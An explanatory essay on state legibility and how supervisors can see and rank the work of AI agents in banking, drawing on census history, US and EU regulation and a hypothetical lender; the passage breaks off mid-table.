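# State capacity and legibility when institutions are run by AI agents

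## What a state must be able to see in order to govern

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions: to gather information, tax, enforce rules and deliver services. Much of it depends on legibility, the extent to which officials can see, count and compare activities they take no part in. A census makes a population legible, a land register does the same for property, and the returns that banks file do it for lending. Banks, insurers, trading firms and public agencies now hand parts of their work to AI agents, AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as approving a loan or sending a payment, with little or no human approval of each step. Regulators, auditors and legislators developed their methods for offices where people kept files, signed them and could answer questions about them. Whether those methods still work when software makes the decisions is partly a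 question about computers, but it is also an old question about states, on which historians, sociologists and political scientists have collected a good deal of evidence.

### State capacity and legibility

The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 essay *The autonomous power of the state* drew a distinction between despotic and infrastructural power that scholars still use. Despotic power is what a ruling elite can do to a society without its agreement. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out policy across the whole territory. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other. An absolute monarch could have a subject arrested on a whim and still have no way of learning what a farmer three provinces away had harvested. A modern tax office has no such power of arrest, but it takes its share of a wage before the worker receives it. A supervisor, an authority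 that examines particular firms for compliance and soundness, can have a similar imbalance. If it has the legal power to close a bank but cannot find out how the bank lends, its power is mostly despotic.

Later definitions of state capacity mostly stay close to infrastructural power. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) defines capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government wants. The same policy will probably produce that outcome in a high-capacity state but may achieve nothing in a low-capacity one. Capacity is hard to measure because nobody can observe this causal link directly. Researchers can, however, observe the resources that strengthen it. The paper treats information as one of the most important of these, because officials can use it across policy areas and because it is useful whatever the current government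 wants.

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its present meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). On Scott's account, early modern rulers knew very little about their subjects and set about rearranging society to make taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion possible. Land is the clearest case. In the villages Scott described, land rights overlapped and changed with circumstances. Villagers could gather firewood in the village woods for their families but not for sale. In a shortage, the village might send a woman who had married in and had no children yet back to her parents. To apply such rules, people had to know who was related to whom and how many children each household had, but they had little need to know who "owned" which field. A tax official instead needed to know what the land yielded and whom to bill. The cadastral map met that need by dividing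 the land into plots and tying each plot to a name in a register.

In retelling the case in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, Lee and Zhang (2013) point out that the surveys also produced new labels, such as "titleholder", which mean nothing to people who never deal with a land office. Permanent surnames have a similar history. Scott found a state project behind them in almost every case, since tax rolls and conscription lists need a fixed way to tell people apart. Local people often resisted because they suspected, with good reason, that a new tax would follow.

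A map of this kind leaves nearly everything out. *Seeing Like a State* says that state simplifications in general "represented only that slice" of a society's activity "that interested the official observer". The book mainly warns of the damage that follows when officials remake life to fit the map. A more practical point is that an activity is only ever legible to someone, for some purpose. For example, a return that gives the total of a bank's overdue loans helps an official who is concerned about solvency, but not one who is concerned about discrimination.

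### Does legibility make a difference?

Governments that know more probably also do more. This is hard to show, because rich and orderly countries tend to have good records along with many other advantages, and because researchers first have to measure legibility.

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measure legibility using the ages that people report to census-takers. When people know their ages, the number of people at each age follows a fairly smooth curve. People who don't know their age guess, and their guesses cluster on round numbers, usually ones ending in 0 or 5. Lee and Zhang argue that people learn their exact ages through dealings with the state. Governments set age limits for school, voting and military service, issue birth certificates, and run the schools that teach the arithmetic needed to work out an age. So a census that records far more 40-year-olds than 41-year-olds suggests that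 officials have had little contact with the people they are counting.

Demographers measure this piling-up with the Myers index. It compares the share of reported ages ending in each digit with the 10 per cent that each digit would have if nobody favoured any of them. Writing $p_d$ for the percentage of ages that end in the digit $d$,

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9} |p_d - 10|.$$

Suppose 20 per cent of reported ages end in 0, 20 per cent end in 5, and 7.5 per cent end in each of the other eight digits. An even distribution would have 10 per cent for each digit, so 0 and 5 are each 10 points too high and the other eight are each 2.5 points too low. These differences add up to 40. The score is half that, 20, because each misreported age is counted twice, as an excess on one digit and a shortfall on another. A score of 20 means that a fifth of the people would have to report a different digit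 to make the distribution even. The maximum is 90, when every reported age ends in the same digit.

Because people die, 20-year-olds outnumber 29-year-olds even where everyone reports their age correctly, so a count that starts at age 20 will show too many ages ending in zero. In 1940, Myers corrected for this by repeating the count ten times, from 20 to 79, then 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88, and adding the results, so that each digit comes first once.

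Switzerland's census of 2000 scores 0.15 on the index and Sierra Leone's of 2004 scores 22, which shows that at least 22 per cent of Sierra Leoneans misreported their ages. Lee and Zhang warn that low scores are less conclusive because errors can cancel out. If people in their twenties who are unsure of their age favour odd digits, and people in their thirties favour even ones, the score can be low despite the errors. Switzerland's score therefore does not show that nearly all the Swiss reported their ages correctly.

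In 2017 Lee and Zhang, writing in the *Journal of Politics*, applied the index to about 370 censuses from more than 120 countries between 1960 and 2012. *Count me if you can*, an essay on religious minorities and legibility in Imperial Russia, reports the same coverage. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article, describes the tests. For taxation, they compared provinces in 12 countries, among them Brazil, India, Italy and Tanzania, with 399 observations in all. They controlled for regional income, distance from the capital, population density and rough terrain, and they took each legibility score from the year before the tax figures, to reduce the chance that tax collection was causing the legibility. More legible provinces collected modestly more income tax, both in total and relative to the size of the provincial economy. An increase of one standard deviation in legibility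 was associated with 0.10 to 0.32 of a standard deviation more revenue, depending on the specification, and with about 0.06 more on the ratio of tax to output.

The public goods analysis compared up to 111 countries. More legible countries had lower infant mortality, higher adult literacy and more children in primary school. For Kenya in the 2000s, the estimates imply that a one standard deviation increase in legibility would be associated with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and an 11 percentage point increase in adult literacy.

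Lee and Zhang describe these results as suggestive and make no causal claim. The literacy result deserves more suspicion than the rest because people learn to calculate their ages at school. In the 2013 paper, the Myers score correlated slightly more strongly with literacy (−0.77) than with birth registration (−0.72). The link between accurate ages and adult literacy is therefore partly built into the measure. The tax and mortality results are less open to this objection, though schooling presumably affects them too.

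Age data can also be bad because people don't want the state to have it. *Count me if you can* examines the Russian census of 1897, where Myers scores ranged from 3.9 to 27.0 across the districts of European Russia. Scores were high in districts dominated by religious minorities, even though the minorities were more literate than the Orthodox population. The empire had long governed its Muslim subjects through their own clerics, who kept the records. When officials tried to standardise administration and count people directly, many communities refused, and in several provinces the government had to call in the army to complete the census. Districts with more minorities and worse age data had also received considerably less state relief in the famine of 1891–92.

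Rulers who cannot observe a region often govern it through local elites, giving up revenue and control. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) describes this arrangement in colonial Mexico. Once rulers have better information, they can monitor those elites, and replacing them with direct agents of the state becomes more attractive.

Other researchers have measured the institutions that gather information rather than the accuracy of the information. Brambor and colleagues built an index that covers 85 states from 1789 onwards and combines five components: a regular census, regular statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a statistical agency. Extensions of the vote tended to coincide with increases in this information capacity, but increases in political competition did not. Tax capacity followed a different pattern of growth, so a state's ability to gather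 information and its ability to collect taxes do not simply rise together.

*No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) argues that knowledge comes before taxation. Its statistical test uses Lee and Zhang's legibility scores, usually for 40 to 60 countries, in the decades from 1980 to 2010. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with tax revenue that is higher by 3.1 per cent of GDP. Legibility has no association with revenue from natural resources, which fits the theory, since a state can collect that revenue without detailed knowledge of its population. It also has no significant association with personal income tax, which fits much less well, because hardly any tax demands more knowledge of the individual. Vom Hau and colleagues suggest that no link appears because the tax is too small in much of the developing world and its rates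 have become too low and flat since the 1980s.

Their history of Chile is more convincing than the regressions, because it shows the order of events. In the 1830s the Chilean census reached about half of the country's administrative units, and its director advised adding 10 per cent to the totals. A land survey at about the same time registered some 12,000 rural properties. In the 1840s the government opened a statistics office, whose handful of officials relied on the Catholic Church's parish registers. Assessors eventually valued more than 43,000 properties. A survey completed in 1874 included towns for the first time, and a tax on urban property followed in 1878. Between 1840 and 1875 revenue from internal taxes grew almost 40-fold. Argentina started from a similar place, with trade taxes providing more than four-fifths of the province of Buenos Aires's revenue from the 1820s to the 1850s.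 It too moved towards taxes that require more knowledge of the taxpayer after it had built up its statistics.

None of this was expensive, but it depended on people who could have refused. Chilean landowners at first distrusted the statisticians because they expected higher taxes. By the late 1860s they thought better economic figures would make prices more predictable, and their association began to press officials for more data.

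### A land register that raised no revenue

Anne Degrave's *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land register that Napoleon's government began in 1807 to map and value every plot in France. The law already required a land tax proportional to income from land, but some owners paid as little as 2.4 per cent and others 50 per cent. Surveyors had covered a third of the country when the empire fell in 1814. A law of 1821 then made the survey optional, passed the cost to the departments and left the valuation, the step that mattered most for tax, to local landowners. Every commune had its map by about 1846.

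The survey advanced canton by canton. Degrave dated it in 2,697 cantons and used the differences in timing to estimate its effects. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave 2024), the working-paper version, gives the detailed results. As the survey spread through a department, land tax receipts did not rise, and if anything they fell. Tax collectors became no more professional, and the government spent as much as before on lodging soldiers with late payers until they paid. A benefit appears only in the long run. In 1881, places where central surveyors had worked before 1821 yielded more direct tax per head than nearby places where landowners had controlled the valuation.

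Officials had said from the start that they wanted a fairer tax, not a larger one, so total revenue is a harsh test of the survey. The 1881 comparison also has a weakness, because the places that central surveyors reached early were closer to administrative capitals and had less forest and rough ground. Degrave could only partly correct for these differences. In the published version, Degrave concludes only that the effects of legibility may stay local under unstable political conditions. France changed regime repeatedly while the surveyors were at work, and the later regimes did not want to tax land more heavily.

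In a very different setting, Phillips's *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age* compared government records of the same schools and clinics across databases and over time to see how well states can read their own facilities. It reached a similar result, finding that not much happens when a school or clinic becomes legible.

Information seems to add to capacity when the authority controls how it is gathered, and when somebody with the power to act wants to use it. A supervisor that relies on records designed by the firm it oversees is in much the same position as the French treasury after 1821, which had a complete set of maps, but the people it wanted to assess had filled in the values.

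### A lender run by AI agents

An AI-run operation is a function of a firm or public agency in which AI agents make or carry out most decisions. A bank with a human board and human branch staff can therefore have an AI-run credit department. A system that reads a loan application, requests a missing payslip, sets the interest rate and releases the money is an agent in this sense, but a program that drafts a letter for an officer to read and sign is not.

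Suppose a lender's agents make 10,000 credit decisions a day, and a person would need 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing a single day's decisions would take about 3,333 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 417 people. A lender that employed that many reviewers would have little reason to use agents. If it instead employs 25 officers and requires their approval for every decision, each officer has 400 cases a day and 72 seconds for each. A person formally approves every loan, but the agents in effect run the operation, so it makes sense to ask who makes the decisions rather than who signs them.

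Outside examiners could review even less of the lender's output. Ten examiners working there for four weeks, doing nothing but reviewing decisions, would get through 4,800, less than half of what the lender produces in a day.

Opacity is another obstacle, besides volume. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm's decisions may be opaque to the people they affect. The first is that a company or government deliberately withholds the details. The second is that most people can't read code. The third is that learning algorithms working at scale combine so many variables, by procedures so unlike human reasoning, that even a specialist with full access struggles to follow them.

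The hypothetical lender could present all three. If it rents its AI model from an outside company, that company may treat the model's workings as a trade secret, and the lender itself may never have seen them. If the supervisor obtains the technical material, it may have no staff who can interpret it. Scale is also a problem, because the agents make 10,000 decisions a day and each one comes from a very large calculation.

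These obstacles have different remedies. A legislature can address secrecy by requiring disclosure, and technical difficulty by paying for specialists, though it may have to outbid technology companies. Neither measure reduces the 3,333 hours. Effort spent on the wrong obstacle is wasted. For example, an authority with no engineers gains nothing from a right to read the supplier's code.

### The chain of oversight

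Very few of the people accountable for a bank's lending ever watch anyone lend. Managers oversee the staff who make the loans, and an external auditor checks the managers' account of the bank. A supervisory agency examines the bank, relying in part on the auditor's work. A legislature questions the agency's head and writes the law the agency applies. Each level depends on what the one below reports, and has got much of its information from files, named officials and interviews.

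At a traditional lender, a manager who doubted a loan could open the credit file and find the application, the proof of income, the loan officer's note explaining the decision, and a signature. The manager could then ask the officer about it. After a few years, managers knew which officers had good judgement and which ones needed their files checked more carefully.

Auditors came to the same files with no prior knowledge of them. They drew a sample, checked that the loans existed and that whoever approved them had the authority to do so, and asked staff to take them through a transaction from beginning to end. They needed to talk to staff because files can be in perfect order even when nobody in the office follows the procedure.

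Bank supervisors used returns in a standard format to compare banks and notice unusual ones. On visits, examiners read files and talked to the loan officer and the head of credit separately. When the two accounts did not match, the examiners knew where to look next. A name on a file also gave the supervisor somebody to warn, fine or bar from the industry.

There is historical evidence that less standardized knowledge also builds state capacity, even though standard returns can make the talking look outdated. Li, Liu and Ma (2026) studied the local gazetteers of imperial China, which were detailed regional encyclopedias, in 267 prefectures between 960 and 1911. The gazetteers helped the state extend its power and infrastructure into the localities because their descriptions were rich, concrete and distinctive. A loan officer's note that a farmer has had one bad harvest in twenty years is this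 type of knowledge, and a quarterly return has no column for it.

Legislators stood furthest from the work. They had annual reports and statistics, and they could summon a minister or the head of an agency, who could answer because they had subordinates to ask. How hard a legislature presses for information affects how well agencies report it. *Politics of Police Data* traces how 19,095 American police agencies responded to official data requests over five decades, and compliance was markedly better in states whose legislatures had more resources.

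This chain never gave a clear view. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) separates what a state's apparatus collects from the distortion that enters as officials report it upwards. Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, draw on fieldwork in a Chinese street-level agency and the US Census Bureau to describe how officials negotiate between accuracy and their organisation's needs when they create, correct, collude over and augment data. Human loan officers wrote up their reasons after the event and covered for colleagues. An AI-run operation has to be at least as open to inspection as human-run ones have been, but it doesn't have to be perfectly open.

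The state may be able to see some things better when agents do the work. Software can log every document an agent opens and every message it sends, which is a fuller record than loan officers kept. Standard returns should also be easy to produce. But the state loses named officials whom it can interview about their decisions. If an examiner at the hypothetical lender picks out one refused application and asks who decided it, the head of credit can explain what the agents are supposed to do, the engineers can explain how they set them up, and the supplier can describe how the model generally behaves, but none of them will have seen the application before the examiner asked.

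## Finding out where AI agents are used and which uses need examination

An examiner needs to know that agents handle a lender's loan applications before asking who refused one. Supervisors may not know this, because a lender can hand its credit decisions to agents without changing anything its customers notice, whereas a bank needs a licence to open and anyone can see a new branch. The lender's software supplier might even add agents to a product the lender already uses. So supervisors have to find the agents first and then choose which to examine, because they will have time for only a few.

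An authority can find out where AI agents are used by surveying the industry, requiring each firm to keep an inventory that examiners may read, or running a register of AI models and agents.

### Surveys of the industry

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, covers the whole sector. The Centre surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to such firms, and 130 central banks and other authorities.

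Among the financial firms, 52 per cent had at least begun to pilot agentic AI, including 23 per cent that had moved past pilots into wider use. The share was 57 per cent among fintechs, the younger firms that deliver finance mainly through technology, and 45 per cent among traditional institutions. Almost all of that gap was in pilots, as 25 per cent of fintechs and 23 per cent of traditional institutions had deployed agents more widely. The Centre compares its result with a survey by the chip maker NVIDIA, in which 21 per cent of financial institutions had put agents into production.

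These percentages count firms rather than decisions, so a bank where agents sort the post and a lender where agents approve every loan could both count as having deployed them. The Centre also asked firms what they use AI for, but that question covered all AI, not just agents. It found that 79 per cent were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes and 54 per cent to model credit risk. These answers don't show how many lenders have an AI-run credit department.

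Most authorities know even less. Of about 120 that answered the question, 24 per cent collected data on how far the firms in their sector had adopted AI. Another 34 per cent planned to start within two years, and 43 per cent had no plans to. Fewer collected more specific data, such as on the quality and governance of firms' AI models (16 per cent) or on possible discrimination (5 per cent).

The Centre acknowledges weaknesses in its sample. It distributed the survey through partner organisations and LinkedIn, participation was voluntary, and respondents assessed themselves. Firms that care about AI were probably more likely to reply, which would raise the adoption figures. The same bias may affect the authorities, in which case the true share that collects data is below 24 per cent. Small firms are over-represented. Of the financial firms, 37 per cent had fewer than 50 employees, and each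 has the same weight in the results as a bank with 50,000. Only two of the 130 authorities were in North America, so the results do not show what American supervisors do.

Self-reported data can be hard to interpret. When the Centre asked 333 firms which rules applied to their use of AI, 216 said that both AI-specific and financial rules applied, and 193 said that they were not currently subject to any requirements on AI. Those numbers add up to 409, so at least 76 firms chose both answers. A company that operates in several countries could truthfully choose both, but other firms may not know which rules apply to them.

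Surveys are cheap, and firms may be more candid when their answers are confidential. But a confidential survey only tells a supervisor how common agents are. To find out which of its own banks use them, the supervisor has to ask the banks directly.

### Inventories kept by firms

American bank supervisors began asking banks about their use of AI in 2026. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters story from June, described new questions about AI in routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.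 State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group published a set of questions and documents for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

A bank can answer such questions properly only if it has its own list of agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent US guidance for examiners, describes what a useful entry might contain. The bank would write down what an agent is and is not for, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank would also record the agent's owner, the origin of the system, its degree of autonomy and the arrangements for monitoring it.

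An inventory of this kind has a big advantage over a survey, because an examiner can pick an entry and inspect the agent. If the law requires the inventory, a false or missing entry also gives the supervisor grounds to act. The weakness is that the firm writes the inventory itself, much as French landowners valued their own land after 1821.

A firm's list of its AI agents can be incomplete or out of date even if no one means to deceive. An employee may connect an agent to the firm's systems without telling the department that keeps the list. A firm that decides to list only "AI models" may omit a program that follows fixed rules, even if the program can move money. An entry can also become outdated, for example when an agent that could only look up account balances gains permission to issue refunds.

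An executive order of December 2020 told US federal agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 20 of these inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The agencies had little commercial reason to hide anything, so supervisors should expect at least as many errors from firms that have such a reason.

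Supervisors can catch some omissions by comparing the inventory with records the firm keeps for other purposes. Payments to AI suppliers should match entries in the inventory, and so should every software account with permission to send money. Supervisors can also compare staff numbers with workload. If the hypothetical lender listed no agents but reported 10,000 credit decisions a day and only 25 credit officers, an examiner would have good reason, even before visiting, to doubt that people were making the decisions.

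### Registers kept by the state

A state could also keep the list itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues for this in detail in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), taking the idea of legibility directly from Scott. Hadfield points out that governments register companies, doctors, cars, pesticides and securities offerings, and that other regulation builds on those registers. The United States has no register specifically for AI, though China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

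Regulators hardly needed to search for older AI systems. A credit-scoring system, for example, had a single purpose and was used inside a bank that regulators already knew. Almost any business can use the general-purpose models that followed ChatGPT, and most information about these models stays inside the companies that build them.

In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national office before deploying them. A developer would disclose, to the government only, the model's parameter count, the amount of computing power and data used to train it, the sources of that data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test, but it would face penalties for fraud or serious omissions. The proposal set the starting threshold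 just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield explains that this threshold marked the limit of what the state knew about models rather than the level at which they become dangerous.

Buyers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already have to check that a new employee may legally work in the country, and banks have to check that a business customer is registered. Under the proposal, a company that paid to use a model would likewise face a penalty if it failed to check the model's registration. Foreign developers would then have to register to find customers, and the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. For a suspension to take effect quickly, the buyer's software might have to check the register each time it called the model.

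A bank supervisor would learn from such a register which advanced models exist, but not which banks use them to approve loans and which use them to summarise meetings. The register would also omit smaller models, which fall below its threshold. Hadfield leaves open whether a firm that downloads a model with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should have to check that the model is registered when using it only for internal work.

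Registering agents would address a different problem, finding someone to hold responsible. If an agent breaks a contract it signed, the injured party may be unable to find out which user to sue. Company law solved a similar problem by requiring every company to file a legal address and name someone to receive court papers. Hadfield proposes that agents also have public, durable and traceable identities. A legislature could require each agent to be publicly linked to an accountable person or business. If it instead let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the register would need to record their assets and obligations. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, so revoking the registration would quickly destroy the agent's commercial value. Private identity schemes are not enough because they bind only their members.

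It is harder to decide what counts as one agent than what counts as one company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone who interacts with it can look up information about it. They thought the case for identifiers was strongest for systems that make financial transactions or contact people. If the hypothetical lender ran a separate instance for each application, it would need 10,000 new identifiers a day. A single identifier for the whole credit system would keep the register short, but an investigator could not use it to tell which instance had refused a particular applicant.

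Identifiers work best when an agent deals with outsiders who have a reason to ask for its identifier. A bank that receives a payment could demand the identifier of the agent that sent it. But an agent that scores loan applications and passes the results to other software inside the lender may never have to show its identifier to anyone.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the provider of a system on its list of high-risk uses to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market or into service. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Public authorities must also register their use of listed systems, but private firms that use them need not. The database will therefore name a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system, as the provider,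 but not a bank that buys the same system from a supplier. The list is organised by purpose and does not include sending payments, however much freedom the agent has.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will now apply to the listed uses, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, European bank supervisors will have to find even credit-scoring systems by other means.

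A compulsory inventory seems the most useful of these tools for supervising particular banks, since only the bank knows what each agent does there. A register would make the inventory easier to check. If a supplier's registered model had been answering a bank's requests for months but was missing from the bank's inventory, the examiner would know to ask about it.

### The US guidance that left agents out

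A long inventory is not much use unless the supervisor can rank its entries. American bank supervisors already had a method for this with older software, called model risk management, which covers the checks by which a bank validates, documents and monitors the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on it, which dated from 2011. The new text is the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and, at the Federal Reserve, as SR 26-2.

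The agencies told banks to fit their checks on models to the risk. They expected the guidance to be most useful for models that support a bank's significant business lines, and most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They described generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left them out of the guidance.

The definition of a model leaves another gap. The agencies define a model as something that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes software that only follows fixed rules without such a theory. At the hypothetical lender, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical program that estimates the chance of default. It would not cover an agent that reads the application, asks for a payslip and decides, because it excludes agentic systems. It also would not cover a simple program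 that sends the money by fixed rules, because that program is not a model.

Reactions differed over what the omission meant. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers now had to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. It also raised legal risk, quoting a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover.

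Others thought that banks and examiners could manage without new rules. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that AI changes too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to deal with its risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already had some tools they could use. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favoured a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI.

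Stanley and Harker are right that a bank still has a duty to lend soundly when an agent makes the loans, but their argument is little help to an examiner who has a list of 200 agents and time to look at ten. Lighter scrutiny of low-risk uses requires somebody to decide which uses are low-risk, and the April guidance gave examiners no method for deciding that for agents.

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress on 24 September. They warned that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and asked Congress to regulate the industry at once while preserving the states' ability to oversee it. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, added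 that state attorneys general should have full authority to enforce the federal rules. The announcement is about AI development in general, not the rules for bank models. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the warning with the approach of federal banking agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar request in March 2021, which asked financial institutions how they used AI, how they controlled it and what difficulties they had. Even if the agencies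 issue the new request, its main weakness will be the same as a survey's, because the banks with the most to explain can choose not to reply.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Despite the title, the framework covers ordinary banking uses such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance did not cover.

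The OCC arranges sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components, human controls and cybersecurity, belong to two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
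| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

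The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who watches while the agent acts by itself. The person on the loop must have the authority and the practical ability to step in.

Ranking uses of AI agents falls under the risk pillar. The OCC suggests that banks may sort their uses into tiers by the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how far the bank has handed over the power to act), and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors that a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how easy the result is to explain, and what else depends on the system. The more serious the consequences, the stronger the case for limits on autonomy, closer human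 review and independent checks.

This is a sensible basis for ranking, and it suits examiners who are not engineers. They may be unable to judge how a model works, but they can find out whether it has permission to send money. The approach works less well when agents share a cause of failure. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to add up their AI risk across the business. Five departments might each run a moderately important agent on the same supplier's model, and an examiner who ranked them separately could miss that one fault would stop all five agents.

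The framework also sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster explains. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is soft as well, so a bank "may" keep a complete inventory, and the bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure. An examiner who finds no inventory can ask why, but can demand one only by connecting its absence to an existing obligation, such as the duty to control credit risk.

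Supervisors had recently made such demands harder for themselves by adopting policies that raised the bar for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to drop these policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Still, the OCC has reason to be cautious about a binding rule, because it expects to revise the framework regularly as the technology changes and a rule would be slower to correct.

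### Ranking two uses at the hypothetical lender

The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The hypothetical lender could easily have both kinds of system.

Suppose a lender's payment agent follows one rule. When the credit system marks a loan as approved, the agent sends the money to the account number on file. If the lender approves 5,000 of its 10,000 daily applications and the average loan is $4,000, the agent pays out $20 million a day. If a software update then corrupts one in every 200 account numbers, the agent sends 25 payments a day, worth about $100,000, to the wrong people until somebody notices. The lender may never recover some of the money. The agent belongs in a high tier because its errors have serious consequences, it has full power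 to act, and nobody checks a payment before it leaves, even though a programmer could explain the agent completely in an afternoon.

The lender's drafting model is far more advanced, but it belongs in a low tier because it cannot act on its own and a person reviews everything it writes. It drafts 500 letters a day to applicants, and 25 officers read and correct 20 each before sending them. If one letter in 50 contains a mistake and the officers catch nine of the day's ten faulty letters, one goes out. That letter can still do harm, particularly if it gives a false reason for refusing a loan, but the lender can usually send a correction.

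The low ranking depends on the officers really reading the letters. If the lender had the model write to all 10,000 applicants, each officer would have 400 letters a day. The model would make 200 mistakes a day, and if the hurried officers caught only half of them, 100 faulty letters would go out instead of one. The lender might then decide that the officers were slowing things down and let the model send its letters directly, which would make it an agent. The OCC framework allows for this, since it suggests that banks reassess a use after a material change. But the model itself would be unchanged, and the bank might not count a new mailing permission as a material change. To notice the change, an examiner would need records of what the model and the officers had been doing.

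## Obtaining records that show what an agent did and why

An agent leaves more records than a loan officer kept in a credit file, but a supervisor may have a right to see some kinds and not others.

### Six levels of access

The least revealing material is the lender's policies and documentation, which describe how it intends an agent to work. The agent's outputs, such as its decisions and letters, reveal more. Black-box access lets someone send a system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, internal workings or logs. Logs of inputs and tool calls record what information an agent received and what it did with other software, such as a credit bureau's database or a payment system. Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender can store that text. The most revealing material, at least in principle, is the model's internals, which are the numbers it computes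 to produce an answer.

Suppose the lender refuses a woman's application for $4,000 on 3 March, and she complains in June. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40 per cent of income. She earns $3,000 a month and would pay $1,050, or 35 per cent, so she should have got the loan. But her credit report still listed a $300-a-month car loan that she had paid off. The agent counted it and arrived at $1,350, or 45 per cent. The examiner doesn't know about the car loan and has to find it.

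| Level of access | What data did the agent use? | Which rule did it apply? | Which model version? | On whose authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and documentation | Only the intended sources | The 40 per cent limit, as intended | The approved version | The managers who approved the agent |
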